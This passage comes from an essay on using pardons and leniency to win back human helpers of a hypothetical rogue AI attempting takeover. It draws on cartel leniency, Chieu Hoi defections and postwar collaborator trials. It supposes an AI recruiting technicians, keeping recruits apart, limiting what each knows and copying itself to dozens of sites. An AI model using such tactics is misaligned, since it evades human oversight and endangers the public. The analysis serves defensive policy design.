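Companies that secretly agree on prices are hard to catch because every member of the cartel gains from silence. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has offered full immunity to the first company that confesses, and immunity is automatic if no investigation has begun. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. In the vitamins cartel, the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed first and paid no criminal fine, while the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche paid 500 million dollars.

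The economist Nathan Miller found that the number of cartels the department exposed jumped after the 1993 change and then fell below its earlier level. He took this as a sign that the policy caught existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so the fall could also mean that the remaining cartels became better at hiding.

The offer works by making members afraid of one another. If the technician thinks there is an even chance that a colleague will confess first and expose her, her chance of conviction rises from 50 to 75 percent, and a full pardon now brings her back if the AI's chance of winning is below 88 percent, instead of 83 percent. An AI can remove much of this fear by keeping its recruits apart, because someone who knows of no accomplices can expect to be first whenever she confesses. Authorities could respond by pardoning only the first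 person to report a particular AI. A recruit wouldn't know how many others the AI had recruited, so she couldn't safely wait.

If only one person can be pardoned, everyone else still faces the threat that keeps them on the AI's side. European competition law deals with this by giving later confessors smaller reductions, up to 50 percent for the second company. A halved sentence wouldn't have tempted the technician while she had an even chance of escaping conviction. But if the first confession led investigators to her workplace and raised her chance of conviction to 90 percent, a halved sentence would win her back at odds below 0.8.

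### Pardon in return for information

In 1963 South Vietnam, with American support, began a programme called Chieu Hoi, or "open arms". It offered amnesty, food and job training to communist fighters who changed sides, and paid for weapons they brought. Some defectors became scouts for American units. By official counts, about 20,000 people defected in 1966, 27,000 in 1967, 18,000 in 1968 and 47,000 in 1969.

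The number of defectors fell in the year of the Tet Offensive, when communist forces attacked cities across the South, and peaked in 1969, after those forces had suffered heavy losses. This fits the return condition, but the government also controlled more villages in 1969, which made it easier to reach a reception centre safely. Most defectors were low-ranking, and officials suspected that some had never been fighters. Paying people to bring in defectors encouraged them to pass off civilians as fighters. When the communists won in 1975, many defectors were at the mercy of the side they had deserted.

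Offering leniency in exchange for useful information has an advantage over offering it until a fixed deadline. The location of a hidden row of machines is valuable only until investigators find it, so a helper who waits to see who wins may have nothing left to trade. Her information would also lower the AI's odds of winning, which might persuade other helpers to abandon it. But an AI could limit what each recruit knew, and those who knew least would then be unable to earn leniency.

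Helpers might also invent information to earn a pardon. Italy gave shorter sentences to members of terrorist and criminal groups who testified against others. In 1983 police arrested the television presenter Enzo Tortora after several such witnesses accused him of drug trafficking for the Naples mafia. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, but an appeal court cleared him in 1986. It would be safer to pardon an AI's helpers for information investigators can check, such as a machine's address or a working password, than for naming colleagues.

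A pardoned technician should not go back to her old job, whatever she offers. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2022) find in *I'll Be Back?* that exiled rulers can cause conflict in the countries they left, and a pardoned helper who kept her access could start helping the AI again.

### What happened to the sentences after 1945

The trials of collaborators after the Second World War show how far a victorious government may carry out a severe threat. Dahl and Elster (2009), in *Dealing with the Past in Scandinavia*, describe how every political party in Denmark and Norway demanded a swift and thorough purge in the autumn of 1945. They place Denmark and France among the milder countries by the share of people punished, and Norway and the Netherlands among the more severe.

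These rough figures leave out killings without trial, of which there were about 9,000 in France. The French death sentences are those passed by the special courts set up to try collaborators.

| Country | People imprisoned per 100,000 inhabitants | Death sentences | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 94 | 6,800 | 770 |
| Denmark | 374 | 78 | 46 |
| Netherlands | 419 | 150 | 40 |
| Belgium | 596 | 2,900 | 242 |
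| Norway | 633 | 30 | 25 |

French and Belgian courts condemned thousands of people to death, many in their absence, but the authorities executed only roughly one in ten. Norway condemned few people and executed most of them. Prison terms shrank too. France held about 40,000 people for collaboration in 1945, 13,000 at the end of 1948 and 62 in 1956, after two amnesty laws.

In *Closing the Books*, Elster (2004) compares more than thirty regime changes and attributes differences in the severity of punishment to economic and political constraints, retributive emotions and party politics. All three can favour leniency as time passes, because anger fades, a country needs its engineers and civil servants back, and parties want the votes of former prisoners and their families. There were also principled reasons for leniency. In September 1945 Mogens Fog, a Danish minister who had helped to lead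 the resistance, warned that punishment alone would produce a caste of outcasts permanently opposed to democracy.

Someone who knows this history will discount a threat. If the technician expects politicians to halve her sentence within a few years, dS falls from 100 to 50 and her threshold for helping falls from 0.83 to 0.71. She also has less reason to confess. If the penalty for confessing halves too, from 80 to 40, she confesses only if the AI's chance of winning is below 0.33, instead of 0.5. If the penalty stays at 80, she doesn't confess at all.

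The last possibility is realistic, because a confessor would face a court early, while people were still angry, whereas a helper who stayed hidden might face one years later. A law passed before any takeover attempt could reduce this problem by fixing the lower penalty for confessors. It could also set a maximum sentence that a calmer government would still be willing to enforce. A twenty-year sentence that a collaborator expects to serve in full would deter her more than a life sentence she expects to end after seven years.

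### Whether the motive should matter

After the war, many defendants in France and Norway asked for leniency because they had later helped the resistance. Elster's *Redemption for wrongdoing* (2006) notes that this plea loses moral and sometimes legal force if the defendant resisted only to redeem himself, or if his earlier acts were too grave to make up for. The French had a mocking name, *naphtalinards*, for army officers who took their uniforms out of mothballs once liberation was near.

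Opportunists are the helpers whom a pardon can bring back, even though they will come back for selfish reasons and courts are right to look down on them. If a court required remorse, the technician would be less willing to confess because she couldn't be sure a judge would believe hers. A condition that can be checked, such as handing over the machines by a certain date, avoids that uncertainty.

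It is harder to decide what to do about people who have done the most harm. René Bousquet ran the Vichy police when they rounded up Jews in Paris in July 1942. In 1949 a French court sentenced him to five years' loss of civil rights but cancelled the penalty at once because he had also helped the resistance. He then had a career in banking, and prosecutors did not charge him with crimes against humanity until 1991.

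Bousquet's treatment was unjust to his victims, but shooting people who change sides, as the Free French did with Pucheu, discourages others from defecting. Peace negotiators face the same difficulty when they need people accused of war crimes to reach an agreement, and JURIST's *Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered* (2026) describes this tension as increasingly visible. An AI's most valuable helper might be an engineer who had copied it to dozens of sites and knew where every copy was. To find the copies in time, a government might have to spare her much of the punishment she deserved, even if people had already died because of what she did.
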